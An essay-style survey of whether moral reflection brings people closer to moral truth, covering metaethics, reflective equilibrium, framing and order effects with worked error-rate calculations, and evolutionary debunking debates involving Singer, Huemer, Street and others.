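# Does moral reflection bring us closer to moral truth? The record of philosophy, ethics experts and AI-assisted reasoning

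## What it would mean for reflection to bring us closer to moral truth

Moral reflection is deliberate reasoning about what is right or valuable. It includes checking one's views for consistency, weighing arguments and debating with other people. Many philosophers hold that such reasoning improves moral beliefs, and people outside philosophy commonly assume that someone who has thought long and carefully about an ethical question is more likely to be right. Whether reflection has this effect depends partly on how people's judgements change when they reflect, which psychologists can study in experiments. It also depends on what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true, which philosophers study in the field of metaethics.

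Reflection usually starts from an intuition, a judgement about a case or principle that seems right before one has an argument for it. A person deciding how much to give to charity, for example, may settle on the first sum that feels right. According to Byrd's *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, reflection in both philosophy and cognitive science involves stepping back from such an impulse and consciously reconsidering it. After doing so, she may choose the same sum or a much larger one.

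Moral reflection takes several forms, which could improve a belief in different ways. Checking for consistency can show a voter that she excuses in her own party what she condemns in the other, and that she has to give up one of the two judgements. Weighing arguments introduces premises she had not thought of, though her verdict then depends on which premises she finds plausible. Correcting for bias means discounting a judgement because of where it came from, as when a landlord distrusts his own first opinion of rent control. Debate supplies facts and objections that a person reasoning alone would miss, but it also favours whoever argues better.

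### Realism and anti-realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. If realism is correct, slavery could be wrong even in a society where nobody objected to it. Anti-realism is the view that no moral truths exist independently of people's attitudes. Each label covers several theories, and the meaning of "closer to the truth" depends on the theory.

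Sinhababu's *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions* describes the main views of moral truth. Non-naturalist realists regard moral properties as abstract, and some of them compare moral knowledge with mathematical knowledge. Naturalistic realists regard moral properties as part of the natural world and open to ordinary empirical methods. David Brink, for example, argues that we can infer apartheid's injustice from what that injustice explains, such as protest and the regime's instability. On both realist views, moral facts do not depend on what a person comes to believe. If 60 of a person's 100 moral beliefs are true, and after a year of reflection 70 of her 100 beliefs are true, she has come closer to the truth whether or not she can tell. Her reliability, the share of true beliefs among those her method produces, has risen from 60% to 70%.

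Constructivists, who are anti-realists, hold that moral properties depend on people's attitudes, much as the deliciousness of a food depends on people's tastes. On this view, moral beliefs can still be true or false, and reflection can still correct them, but the standard is what people value. For some constructivists, the standard is a person's idealised values, those she would hold after fully informed and careful reflection. Error theorists such as John Mackie hold that there are no moral properties, so all moral beliefs are false and replacing one with another brings nobody closer to the truth. Noncognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs, so on their view reflection cannot make them more accurate. But as Demaree-Cotton (2016) notes in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, noncognitivists may still call a way of judging unacceptable without calling it prone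 to error.

### Reflective equilibrium

The dominant method of reflection in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which the American philosopher John Rawls set out in 1971. People using it adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, at which point they have reached equilibrium. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who is considering the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that one particular lie would not be. Suppose the lie would hide a refugee from people who mean to kill him. She may weaken the principle to "lying is wrong unless it prevents grave harm to an innocent person", or keep it and conclude that she must not lie even here. If she weakens it, she tests the new version on further cases, such as a doctor who conceals a fatal diagnosis, and may have to revise again.

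According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted reflection to start only from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the result. The entry also distinguishes a narrow form of the method, which only tidies up a person's initial judgements, from the wide form that most philosophers endorse. In the wide form, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, and may revise or give up any of her initial judgements.

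Some realists treat the result as evidence of objective moral truth. Rawls claimed less. He called the method "a kind of psychology" that need not presuppose such truths, and he allowed that one person might reach different equilibria depending on where she started and how her reflection went. Richard Brandt objected that a person's initial confidence in a judgement is no reason to think it credible, so a well-ordered set of beliefs might be coherent fiction. Defenders reply that someone who has worked through all the relevant arguments is at least better justified than someone who has not. They may be right, but better justification does not show that her judgements have become more accurate.

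### No answer list

Psychologists can measure such a gain in other fields. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people first answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but a moment's reflection shows that it costs 5. Because the puzzle has a known answer, researchers can establish that people who reconsider do better. Nobody has a comparable answer for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a side track where it will kill one. As Demaree-Cotton points out, people do not broadly agree on which moral claims are true. Researchers cannot rely on a panel of experts for the answers either, because the research is partly meant to find out whether experts judge better.

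Researchers have therefore turned to indirect measures, beginning with whether judgements stay the same when only irrelevant things change. An order effect is a change in judgement caused only by the order in which people see cases, and a framing effect is one caused only by how the same facts are worded. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments on framing and moral judgement and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after they corrected for positive results being published more often. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that order effects also seem genuine, but that the evidence for an influence from passing feelings of disgust is too weak to accept. Training may offer little protection, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that order and framing effects were no smaller among expert philosophers.

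Shifts of this kind reveal error even when we don't know the right answer, because whether an act is right can't depend on how someone words the question. But calling a factor irrelevant is itself a moral claim. Hardly anyone would dispute that order is irrelevant, but other cases are less clear. Some experimenters change the person at the trolley switch from "John" to "you", and Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is irrelevant, since readers know things about their own motives and feelings that they don't know about John's. Immunity to these shifts also proves little by itself, since someone who answers "forbidden" to every question would show no order effects.

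Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that the wording of a case may alter how strongly a person holds an intuition even when her answer stays the same. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports experiments in which moral judgements fully reversed when the researchers changed the task through which people expressed them.

Consistency among a person's own beliefs gives a similar kind of evidence. If she believes both that a practice is permissible and that it is not, one of her beliefs is false, and Sinhababu points out that she can know this without knowing which. But if she removes the contradiction by dropping the true belief, she becomes more consistent and less accurate. A thoroughgoing bigot may also hold false moral beliefs that don't contradict each other.

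Convergence is growing agreement among people who have considered a question carefully. Persistent disagreement limits how accurate the group can be, since contradictory answers cannot all be right. Agreement is harder to interpret. People may agree because each has found the truth, or because they had the same teachers and those who disagreed left the field.

People who change their minds after reflection usually think their new view is better than the old one. This later endorsement is limited evidence of progress, because the person who did the reflecting is also judging the result, and people who convert in opposite directions both report it. It would be stronger evidence if people kept the views they had reflectively endorsed, but there is little data on whether they do. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) describes the stability of moral judgements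 over time as a relatively neglected question. Constructivists have reason to give later endorsement more weight than realists do, because on some versions of constructivism, what a person would endorse after ideal reflection determines which moral claims are true for her.

Finally, many moral disputes depend partly on facts, and the factual part can often be checked against known answers. Two doctors who share a moral theory may disagree about whether a treatment is obligatory because they disagree about whether it is safe. Researchers can find out which doctor was right about its safety, but that alone wouldn't show who has the better values. The factual and moral parts are also not always easy to separate. Sinhababu gives the example of false beliefs about the mental capacities of women and ethnic minorities, which people have often adopted to rationalise a sense that these groups were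 morally inferior. Someone who gave up such a belief could still hold these groups in contempt.

### A minimum error rate from order effects

Order effects allow one firm calculation even without a list of correct answers. Suppose two groups judge the same act as part of a set of cases, which each group sees in a different order. A share *a* of the first group and a share *b* of the second call the act permissible, and everyone else calls it impermissible. Suppose also that the act has one correct verdict, the same for both groups.

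If the correct verdict is "permissible", the shares in error are 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. If it is "impermissible", they are *a* and *b*. Either way the two error rates differ by |*a* − *b*|. Neither can be below zero, so the larger must be at least |*a* − *b*|, and hence

average error rate ≥ |*a* − *b*| / 2,

where the average gives the two groups equal weight.

Suppose 90% of one group and 60% of another judge an act permissible. The gap is 30 percentage points, so the average error rate of the two groups is at least 15%. If the act is permissible, 10% of the first group and 40% of the second are wrong, an average of 25%. If it is impermissible, the average is 75%. Both averages exceed the minimum because people also disagree within each group, and the gap doesn't capture that disagreement. The average error rate equals the minimum only when everyone in one group is right. For example, if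 the act is permissible and 100% of one group and 70% of the other judge it so, the error rates are 0% and 30%, which average 15%.

The calculation assumes that there is a single correct verdict, which the order of presentation cannot change. A noncognitivist would reject this assumption, as would a constructivist who thinks that the truth about the act can differ from person to person. Two small groups will also usually give slightly different percentages even if order has no influence, so the result applies to people in general only where the gap is larger than chance would explain.

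Demaree-Cotton reads the gap as the share of people who would have answered differently in the other order. Each of them would be wrong in one order and right in the other, so the average error rate is at least half the gap. In one of her examples, an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. When participants read about a stranger buying the car first and a friend last, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. The 22-point gap implies an average error rate of at least 11%. Across the published order and wording effects she collected, an average of about 20% of people would have switched answers, with a range from 4% to 40%.

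From this she concludes that even the affected intuitions are about 80% reliable, which she thinks may well be enough for initial justification. She rightly rejects the common inference that if one wording can produce "right" and another "wrong", the judgements must be only 50% reliable, since most people would not switch. But her 80% measures stability, and the four in five who would give the same answer in either order could all be wrong. The figure does put a ceiling on accuracy, since if 20% switch, the average across the two orders cannot exceed 90%.

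Even the 20% may be too low. If 25% of people switch one way and 5% switch the other, the groups differ by only 20 points, although 30% of people have switched. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups cannot accurately show how large such effects are. They tested the same people under different framings and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Outside the laboratory, several influences may also act at once. If three of them each had an independent 20% chance of deciding a judgement, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton considered this possibility but knew of no experiment that had tested it.

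### Estimating reliability from non-moral evidence

Sinhababu proposes a more ambitious way to work without a list of correct moral answers. It uses the truth ratio of a belief-forming process, which is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. Vision in daylight has a high truth ratio and wishful thinking a low one. Researchers would first group the mind's ways of forming beliefs into processes by causal mechanism, then estimate each process's truth ratio. Finally, they would adjust their confidence in a moral belief according to the truth ratio of the process that produced it, taking account of any other evidence. They would do all this without assuming that any particular moral belief is true.

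Sinhababu offers two ways to make the estimate. One is to check the non-moral beliefs that come from the same process. He compares this to Galileo's telescope, whose accuracy with distant objects on earth was evidence that it also showed Jupiter's moons accurately, long before anyone could check the moons independently. His moral example involves large numbers. People often place one million halfway between one thousand and one billion on a number line, when it belongs very close to one thousand. Researchers also asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 seabirds from an oil spill, and the median offers were $80, $78 and $88. If a single process with a poor grasp of magnitude produces both results, its errors with numbers are a reason to distrust its moral judgements about large harms.

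The other way is to count contradictions. If a process leads some people to condone genocide and others to condemn it, it has produced false beliefs whichever side is right. A process that puts equal numbers of people on each side of a question does no better than a coin toss. Sinhababu adds that such a poor record also counts against the process on questions where everyone agrees.

To show where the method could lead, he outlines an argument for ethical hedonism, the theory that pleasure alone is good in itself. Introspection is reliable about the brightness of a colour or the loudness of a sound as one experiences it. Perhaps the belief that pleasure is good also comes from introspection, while all other basic moral beliefs come from emotional responses that conflict from person to person. If so, the evidence would favour hedonism. He presents this as a hypothesis for scientists to test.

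Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, denies that anyone can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, and concludes that these principles must rest on some appeal to human judgement. Sinhababu disagrees with Knight less than it seems, because he offers an inductive inference that yields probabilities, and even his argument for hedonism needs somebody to judge that pleasure is good. The neutral facts only help to decide how far to trust that judgement. A more serious doubt is whether moral and non-moral beliefs come from the same processes. What people would pay to save seabirds, for instance, may reflect their budgets as much as any moral belief.

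The same doubt applies to reflection. According to Byrd's review, people who do well on puzzles like the bat and ball also tend to reason better about probability and spot fake news more accurately. If careful thought is one process whatever its subject, this is some evidence for moral reflection. Byrd is not convinced, because it is not obvious that catching slips in simple puzzles makes anyone's philosophical beliefs better. Careful thinkers also reach contradictory conclusions, which would lower the estimate of reflection's truth ratio. Sinhababu assigns no truth ratio to reflection, and he says his psychological examples are illustrations that still need empirical support.

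## The case that careful reflection leads toward moral truth

Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, and Michael Huemer, an American philosopher and moral realist, both think people can find out which of their moral beliefs have suspect causes, reason their way past those beliefs and end up nearer the truth. Like most philosophers who are optimistic about reflection, they don't claim that ordinary moral thinking is sound. Singer holds that evolution explains much of common morality without justifying it, and Huemer allows that perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs amount to knowledge.

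### Reasoning past an intuition

*Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) starts from two versions of the trolley problem. In the original version, most people would divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people think this would be wrong, although it would also kill one person and save five. Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies both answers. One candidate is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas diverting the trolley uses nobody. But in another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley would stop only because it hits a large man on the loop. Diverting it would use him as a means, yet most people still approve.

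Singer, drawing on the work of the psychologist Joshua Greene, thinks the causes of these judgements explain the pattern better than any principle does. For most of our evolutionary history people could inflict violence only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and we have inherited an immediate emotional response to the thought of doing so. We have no such inherited response to throwing a railway switch. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other only in the past two centuries.

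Greene's brain scans gave Singer a reason to think that some people can overcome the emotional response. Compared with those who disapproved of pushing the stranger, the minority who approved took longer to answer and showed more activity in brain areas associated with cognition. Singer infers that they felt the same aversion and then thought further. He doesn't claim that this is common, and he accepts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's evidence that everyday moral reasoning mostly rationalises a verdict people have already reached.

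The brain data support less of this argument than they seem to. Singer called them preliminary, and *Fresh Air?*, a later discussion of his argument, notes that further research led to a slight revision of Greene's conclusion. Slowness also doesn't make an answer more accurate, and Singer himself says such data cannot prove a moral view right or wrong. He relies on the premise that physical closeness makes no moral difference. Many people would accept this premise, but it is a moral judgement, and it implies only that we should treat the two cases alike. Someone could do that by deciding that diverting the trolley is also wrong. To reach the opposite conclusion, Singer needs the further judgement that five deaths are worse than one. He calls this a rational intuition, unlike the ones he rejects, because natural selection would not have given us a concern for strangers as such.

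This puts Singer at odds with reflective equilibrium. If our considered judgements come from evolved responses, he sees little point in building a theory to match them. Unlike a scientific theory, which has to explain its data, a moral theory tells us what to do, and he thinks it could reject every common intuition and still be better than its rivals. He doesn't object to a version of the method wide enough to permit this, though he thinks it would no longer be distinctive. Optimists therefore disagree about which kind of reflection to trust.

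### Impartial benevolence

Singer later developed the argument with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. They began with a problem the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had left unsolved. Sidgwick thought that reason supports universal benevolence, the principle that we should do what is best for everyone, counting each person's good equally. But he thought reason equally supports egoism, the principle that we should each do what is best for ourselves. He could not say what reason requires when the two conflict.

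De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to break the tie with a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because its causes have no connection with its truth. The American philosopher Sharon Street had argued that natural selection shaped all our values without regard to truth, and that reflection inherits the bias. They reply that this applies to some moral beliefs much more than to others. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016) explains that we would expect evolution to produce concern for ourselves, our relatives, people who return favours, and members of a group of at most about 200, but not for strangers who can offer nothing back, because helping them at a cost to oneself usually lowers one's chances of leaving descendants. They conclude that people more probably came to believe in universal benevolence by using reason.

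That raises the question of why anyone would have such an ability if it doesn't help them survive. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015), a blog post, quotes the answer the two philosophers gave in 2012. They argued that the general ability to reason, which helped our ancestors solve practical problems, also lets people do advanced physics and grasp moral truths, and that natural selection could not easily have kept one of these capacities without the others.

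Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, objects that egoism resists evolutionary debunking at least as well as benevolence does. Natural selection would favour some bias towards oneself together with concern for one's kin, who share many of one's genes, rather than pure egoism or pure benevolence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that egoism isn't quite what evolution would select for. They answer that it is still more suspect than benevolence, because looking after oneself normally helps one to reproduce, whereas sacrifice for strangers normally hinders it.

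Guy Kahane raises a more serious objection in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in, so we also need beliefs such as that suffering is bad. Kahane points out that few moral beliefs have a plainer evolutionary explanation, since a creature that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality towards oneself and one's family, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and then universal benevolence gives no guidance. If the belief about suffering can be justified despite its origin, partiality may be too.

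De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated this objection, arguing that if evolution explains belief in every theory of well-being, it weakens none of them relative to the others. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great. If they learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should not simply resume the disagreement.

Showing that evolution does not explain a belief does not show that the belief is true. The blog post argues that if belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a general ability to reason, we can explain it without supposing that it is true. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, also sketches a possible debunking explanation for the principle. Singer and de Lazari-Radek's argument therefore depends on the premise that reason tracks moral truth when evolved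 preferences aren't steering it. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive". Even that may be too generous, because the argument gives some reason to trust benevolence more than egoism but much less reason to trust either.

### The comparison with mathematics

The American philosopher William FitzPatrick defends a more general form of that premise. He argues that evolutionary debunking arguments against moral realism fall far short of their aims. Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, but selection doesn't determine what people conclude when they train that intelligence and apply it to a subject with its own standards. A mathematician believes a theorem about infinite sets because she has followed the proof, not because knowing it helped her ancestors survive. FitzPatrick claims that trained moral reflection can be partly autonomous of evolution in the same way.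 A person who has learned to draw distinctions, test principles and answer objections may hold a moral belief because of the reasons for it, even if she began with evolved sentiments.

This claim is modest, because it requires only that some moral beliefs come about in this way. But an exchange between Crisp and his opponents exposes a weakness in the comparison. Crisp observed that evolution presumably explains our ability to do arithmetic, yet this gives nobody a reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answered that bad arithmetic would not have helped our ancestors to survive, whereas holding only true moral principles gave them no such advantage. Mathematicians can thus start from elementary beliefs that practical success has tested and extend them by proofs that others can check line by line, while moral philosophers have no comparable test for their starting points.

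McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, argues that moral reflection isn't autonomous at all, because it depends on a grasp of moral properties, and people evolved that grasp before they began to reflect. FitzPatrick could answer that reflection often overturns the sentiments it began with. But if it does so only by appealing to other evolved sentiments, the reasoner's conclusions still depend on evolution. FitzPatrick's argument succeeds only if we can recognize some moral reasons without relying on such sentiments, and the example of mathematics shows at most that this is possible.

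### Convergence under ideal conditions

In *On What Matters* (2011), the British philosopher Derek Parfit claimed that nearly everyone would hold similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and reflected on them carefully, and were free of distorting influences. Present disagreement doesn't refute this claim, since nobody meets these ideal conditions. But Parfit thought that if people would still disagree deeply under them, it would be hard to maintain that human beings can recognise moral truths.

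His claim is difficult to test because anyone can say that a dissenter's judgement is distorted. The claim is empty unless we can identify the distortion without relying on the dissenter's conclusion. Parfit's own disagreement with Singer and de Lazari-Radek illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that after a shipwreck you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. Parfit thought you would have sufficient reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek deny that you have more reason to save yourself than the stranger, and they suspect that evolved partiality lies behind his intuition. Parfit gave this independent diagnosis some weight but didn't find it decisive. All three were realists who knew each other's arguments well. Crisp responds to disagreements of this kind by suspending judgement. His own views still seem true to him, but he sees no good reason to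 think himself a better judge than the philosophers who disagree with him.

If people did converge, their agreement would be evidence of truth only under certain conditions. Suppose five judges all give the same answer about whether an act is permissible. Each judge is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and we thought both answers equally likely before hearing from them.

Suppose first that their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or about 16.8%, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Given that they agree, the probability that they are right is

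0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 98.6%.

Now suppose that all five learned the same bias from one teacher, and that this bias determines every answer they give. Each is still right 70% of the time, but on any given question they are either all right or all wrong. Their agreement is therefore no stronger evidence than one judge's answer, and the probability that they are right stays at 70%.

Most real groups fall in between. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the bias determined every answer, and that otherwise the judges decided independently. The table gives the probability that a unanimous answer is correct.

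| Number of judges who agree | Independent errors | One-in-five chance of a shared bias | Shared bias settles every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 82% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 73% | 70% |

In the middle column, agreement among ten judges is less convincing than agreement among five. Ten independent judges of this quality would all agree only about 3% of the time, so their unanimity suggests that something other than independent judgement produced it.

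Independence is also not enough. If each judge were right only 30% of the time, five independent judges who agreed would have a 1.4% chance of being right. Convergence makes a conclusion more likely to be true only if the individual judges are already reliable.

When people agree about morality, their judgments are rarely close to independent. Philosophers read the same books, and all human beings share an evolutionary history. Singer himself warns that intuitions found in every culture may reflect only that shared history. Agreement is stronger evidence when it is among people with different upbringings and opposed interests, and stronger still when the conclusion contradicts what they wanted to believe.

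De Lazari-Radek and Singer appeal to convergence on benevolence among thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. These traditions did not all develop their views independently, since Christianity grew out of Judaism, and Buddhism and Hinduism influenced each other for centuries in India. Crisp doubts that the traditions agree on the relevant principle, because most of their teachings on beneficence concern social roles or reciprocity rather than counting everyone's good equally. He adds that an egoist could find support in them for a reasonable self-love.

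### The drift toward liberal values

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer argues that societies have converged on liberal values because those values are correct and people have gradually come to see that they are. He uses "liberalism" broadly, for an outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Societies across the world have moved towards this outlook over many centuries, and faster in the last two, on issues including slavery, torture, war and votes for women.

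Huemer reaches this conclusion partly by rejecting rival explanations. If liberal values had always helped people reproduce, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they never helped, evolution explains only illiberal beliefs, and Huemer is glad to see those debunked. If they began to help only recently, the change came too fast for genes to explain. There is no reason to think that American racists in the 1960s lost ground by having fewer children. He also considers whether an evolved disposition makes people liberal once they are rich and secure, and replies that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. Culture is not a sufficient explanation either, because we would still need to know why so many cultures changed in the same direction on so many issues.

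Huemer argues that reflection works slowly and through a minority. In every society, some people are a little less biased than most and notice some of its moral errors, though they seldom see far beyond their own time. The English philosopher John Locke, for example, defended religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks such people tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions. They move opinion a short way, the next reformers start from there, and the corrections add up even though nobody escapes bias entirely.

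He can then say that slavery ended because it was unjust, without claiming that injustice is a physical force. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and slavery is seriously unjust, then people were likely to recognise its injustice eventually and abolish it.

Huemer's argument depends mostly on the premise that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. He supports it by assuming that human beings can gain some knowledge by reason alone, as in mathematics, and that this ability extends to ethics. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept his whole account of history and still deny that the changes it describes are progress.

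Rival explanations could also account for changes on many issues at once. Excluded groups may have gained money, education and political organisation, and then used them to demand equal treatment. That would give the changes a common direction whether or not anyone had detected a moral truth. Cofnas, too, offers a debunking explanation of moral progress. Countries also conquered, traded with and imitated one another, so agreement among nearly 200 of them is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent verdicts would be. Huemer's case is stronger where powerful people gave up a practice that benefited them, because self-interest is then a less likely explanation of their change of mind.

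### Good methods and misleading evidence

Critics of reflection often point out that intelligent people have reflected carefully and reached terrible conclusions. Optimists can reply that no method, including science, guarantees true conclusions from misleading evidence. In the sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe looked for the small yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions that a moving earth should produce. He found none and counted this against the idea that the earth moves. The stars were too distant for his instruments to detect the shift, but people don't generally conclude from his mistake that astronomical reasoning is worthless.

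Huemer gives a similar reply to the complaint that we condemn slavery only because our culture taught us to. Most people who know that the earth is about 4.5 billion years old have simply trusted their society's experts. In the Middle Ages, the same trust would have led them to believe that an imbalance of four bodily fluids causes disease. He argues that they nonetheless know the earth's age because a reliable process produced what experts now teach, and he thinks a reliable process also produced the present condemnation of slavery.

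The reply succeeds against anyone who demands that reflection never fail. But we trust astronomy partly because astronomers with better instruments eventually detected the shift, in 1838. Moral reflection can correct itself similarly when the misleading evidence is factual. A defender of slavery who relied on false reports about enslaved people's abilities could have discovered the error by meeting them or reading what they wrote. It is harder to see what would correct the error when the misleading evidence consists of moral intuitions themselves. Optimists have to assume that people's intuitions don't all err in the same direction, so that people can use the sound ones to identify the mistaken ones.

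## The case that reflection cannot be trusted to find moral truth

Sceptics about reflection argue that people can check a moral belief only by using other moral beliefs. They conclude that nobody can establish what optimists assume, that people have enough sound intuitions to expose the mistaken ones. Most of these sceptics doubt the beliefs that people reason from, rather than logic or careful thought itself. Some also doubt that people reason honestly about beliefs they already hold.

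### Consistency from a bad start

Suppose that Maria and Tom both hold three beliefs:

1. Eating animals is morally fine.
2. Causing needless suffering is wrong.
3. Eating animals causes needless suffering.

These can't all be true, since the second and third together imply that the first is false. When Maria notices this, she rejects the first, which she holds least firmly, and stops eating meat. Tom holds the third least firmly, so he decides that the suffering isn't needless and keeps eating meat. Both are now consistent, but Maria thinks eating animals is wrong and Tom thinks it is fine, so at least one of them is mistaken.

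Reflection may even have made both of them less accurate. Suppose exactly one of the three original beliefs is false, so each person began with two true beliefs. The table shows how many questions each person is right about after reflecting.

| The false belief | Maria and Tom before reflecting | Maria, who rejects belief 1 | Tom, who rejects belief 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
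| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Someone who rejects the false belief ends up right about everything. Someone who rejects a true belief keeps the old error and adds a new one. If *p* is the probability that the rejected belief is the false one, the expected number of correct answers after reflection is

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*,

which is greater than two only if *p* is more than one half. Choosing at random would give a *p* of one third and an expected 1.67 correct answers, which is worse than leaving the contradiction alone. Becoming consistent therefore helps only if the firmness of people's beliefs is a fairly good guide to their truth.

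A realist can reply that people tend to be surest of what they have the most evidence for. Maria and Tom can also gather more evidence. Tom could find out how farms treat animals and whether he would stay healthy without meat, and he might notice that he would condemn the same treatment of dogs. All this would give him reason to reconsider his view. But whether suffering is needless when it gives people a pleasant meal is partly a moral question, and Tom could also make his views consistent by deciding that it is acceptable to treat dogs the same way.

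In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. If he adjusts his other beliefs to fit, he could follow the method of reflective equilibrium faultlessly and still hold this belief at the end, when it would be as unreasonable as it was at the start.

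Defenders of reflective equilibrium could require it to start only from judgements that are reasonable to hold. Kelly and McGrath think its success would then depend mostly on whatever makes those judgements reasonable, which the method doesn't explain. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who regards reflective equilibrium as the only defensible method in ethics, accepts something similar, writing that its force depends on "the substantive merits of the judgments we make along the way". Kelly and McGrath's argument shows that good procedure isn't enough, but most people may still start from reasonable beliefs and improve on them. Sceptics who deny this need an argument about where people's moral beliefs come from.

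### Correcting evolved values with evolved values

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues from the claim that evolution has enormously influenced what people value. She asks realists how this influence is related to the moral truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, our values could match those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If realists say instead that evolution led our ancestors towards moral truth, Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation than the obvious alternative, that some values caused people to leave more descendants.

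Street argues that reflection offers no escape from evolution's influence, because people can only examine and reject their evolved values by appealing to other values. A father who wonders whether he should favour his own children may appeal to fairness, for example, but evolution has influenced people's sense of fairness too. She compares this to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". McKay defends her with the example of a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. Thinking hard about the data won't make them accurate, though he might be able to correct them using what he has learned elsewhere. McKay argues that moral reasoners have no such independent source.

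Some realists reply that evolution could have led people towards moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a particular moral claim and argues that realists can answer Street whether it is true or false. He thinks her dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced about moral knowledge.

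Others look for moral beliefs that evolution didn't produce. The American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau suggests that if we can identify evolved beliefs by how they help us survive and reproduce, we can also identify beliefs that don't help in this way. One candidate is the belief that all people have equal moral worth. We could then start our reflection from these beliefs, much as Singer and de Lazari-Radek start from universal benevolence.

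McKay has two answers to this. First, many beliefs that biology doesn't explain have spread through culture, and they may have spread because they helped a culture to conquer its neighbours, grow rich or raise large families, whether or not they are true. Second, he denies that a belief is safer if no kind of selection influenced it. Natural selection explains why our eyesight is mostly accurate, because animals that saw badly tended to die. If selection had no influence on some way of forming moral beliefs, we would have no comparable explanation of why it would be accurate. This second answer is a serious problem for Shafer-Landau, though it doesn't affect FitzPatrick's claim that people can acquire reliable moral judgement through training. McKay, a theist, thinks realists could answer the challenge by appealing to God's influence on evolution.

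### A mixture of true and false beliefs

Street's argument against reflection requires people's starting moral beliefs to be mostly false. If most of them were true, people might be able to use them to correct the rest. Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, thinks Street cannot show that they are mostly false without also undermining what we know about the physical world. When we explain why eyesight is reliable, we assume that the world is roughly as it looks. If we may assume that, Hayward argues, we may also assume that morality has something to do with cooperation and concern for others. On that assumption, evolution explains why at least some of our moral beliefs are true, because it favoured people who cooperated.

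This only partly helps realists. Natural selection would also have favoured nepotism, and different societies have adopted moral codes that contradict each other, so some of those codes must be wrong. Hayward concludes that people begin with a mixture of true and false moral beliefs, and argues that they cannot tell which are which by reflecting.

Hayward doesn't think Maria and Tom can go by how plausible a belief seems. A medieval samurai might be surest of his beliefs about honour and less sure that he should be kind to strangers, although the second belief is more likely to be true. False moral beliefs often helped people to survive, and they would have been less useful if people could see through them. If Hayward is right, we have little reason to think that Maria and Tom will reject the false belief more than half the time.

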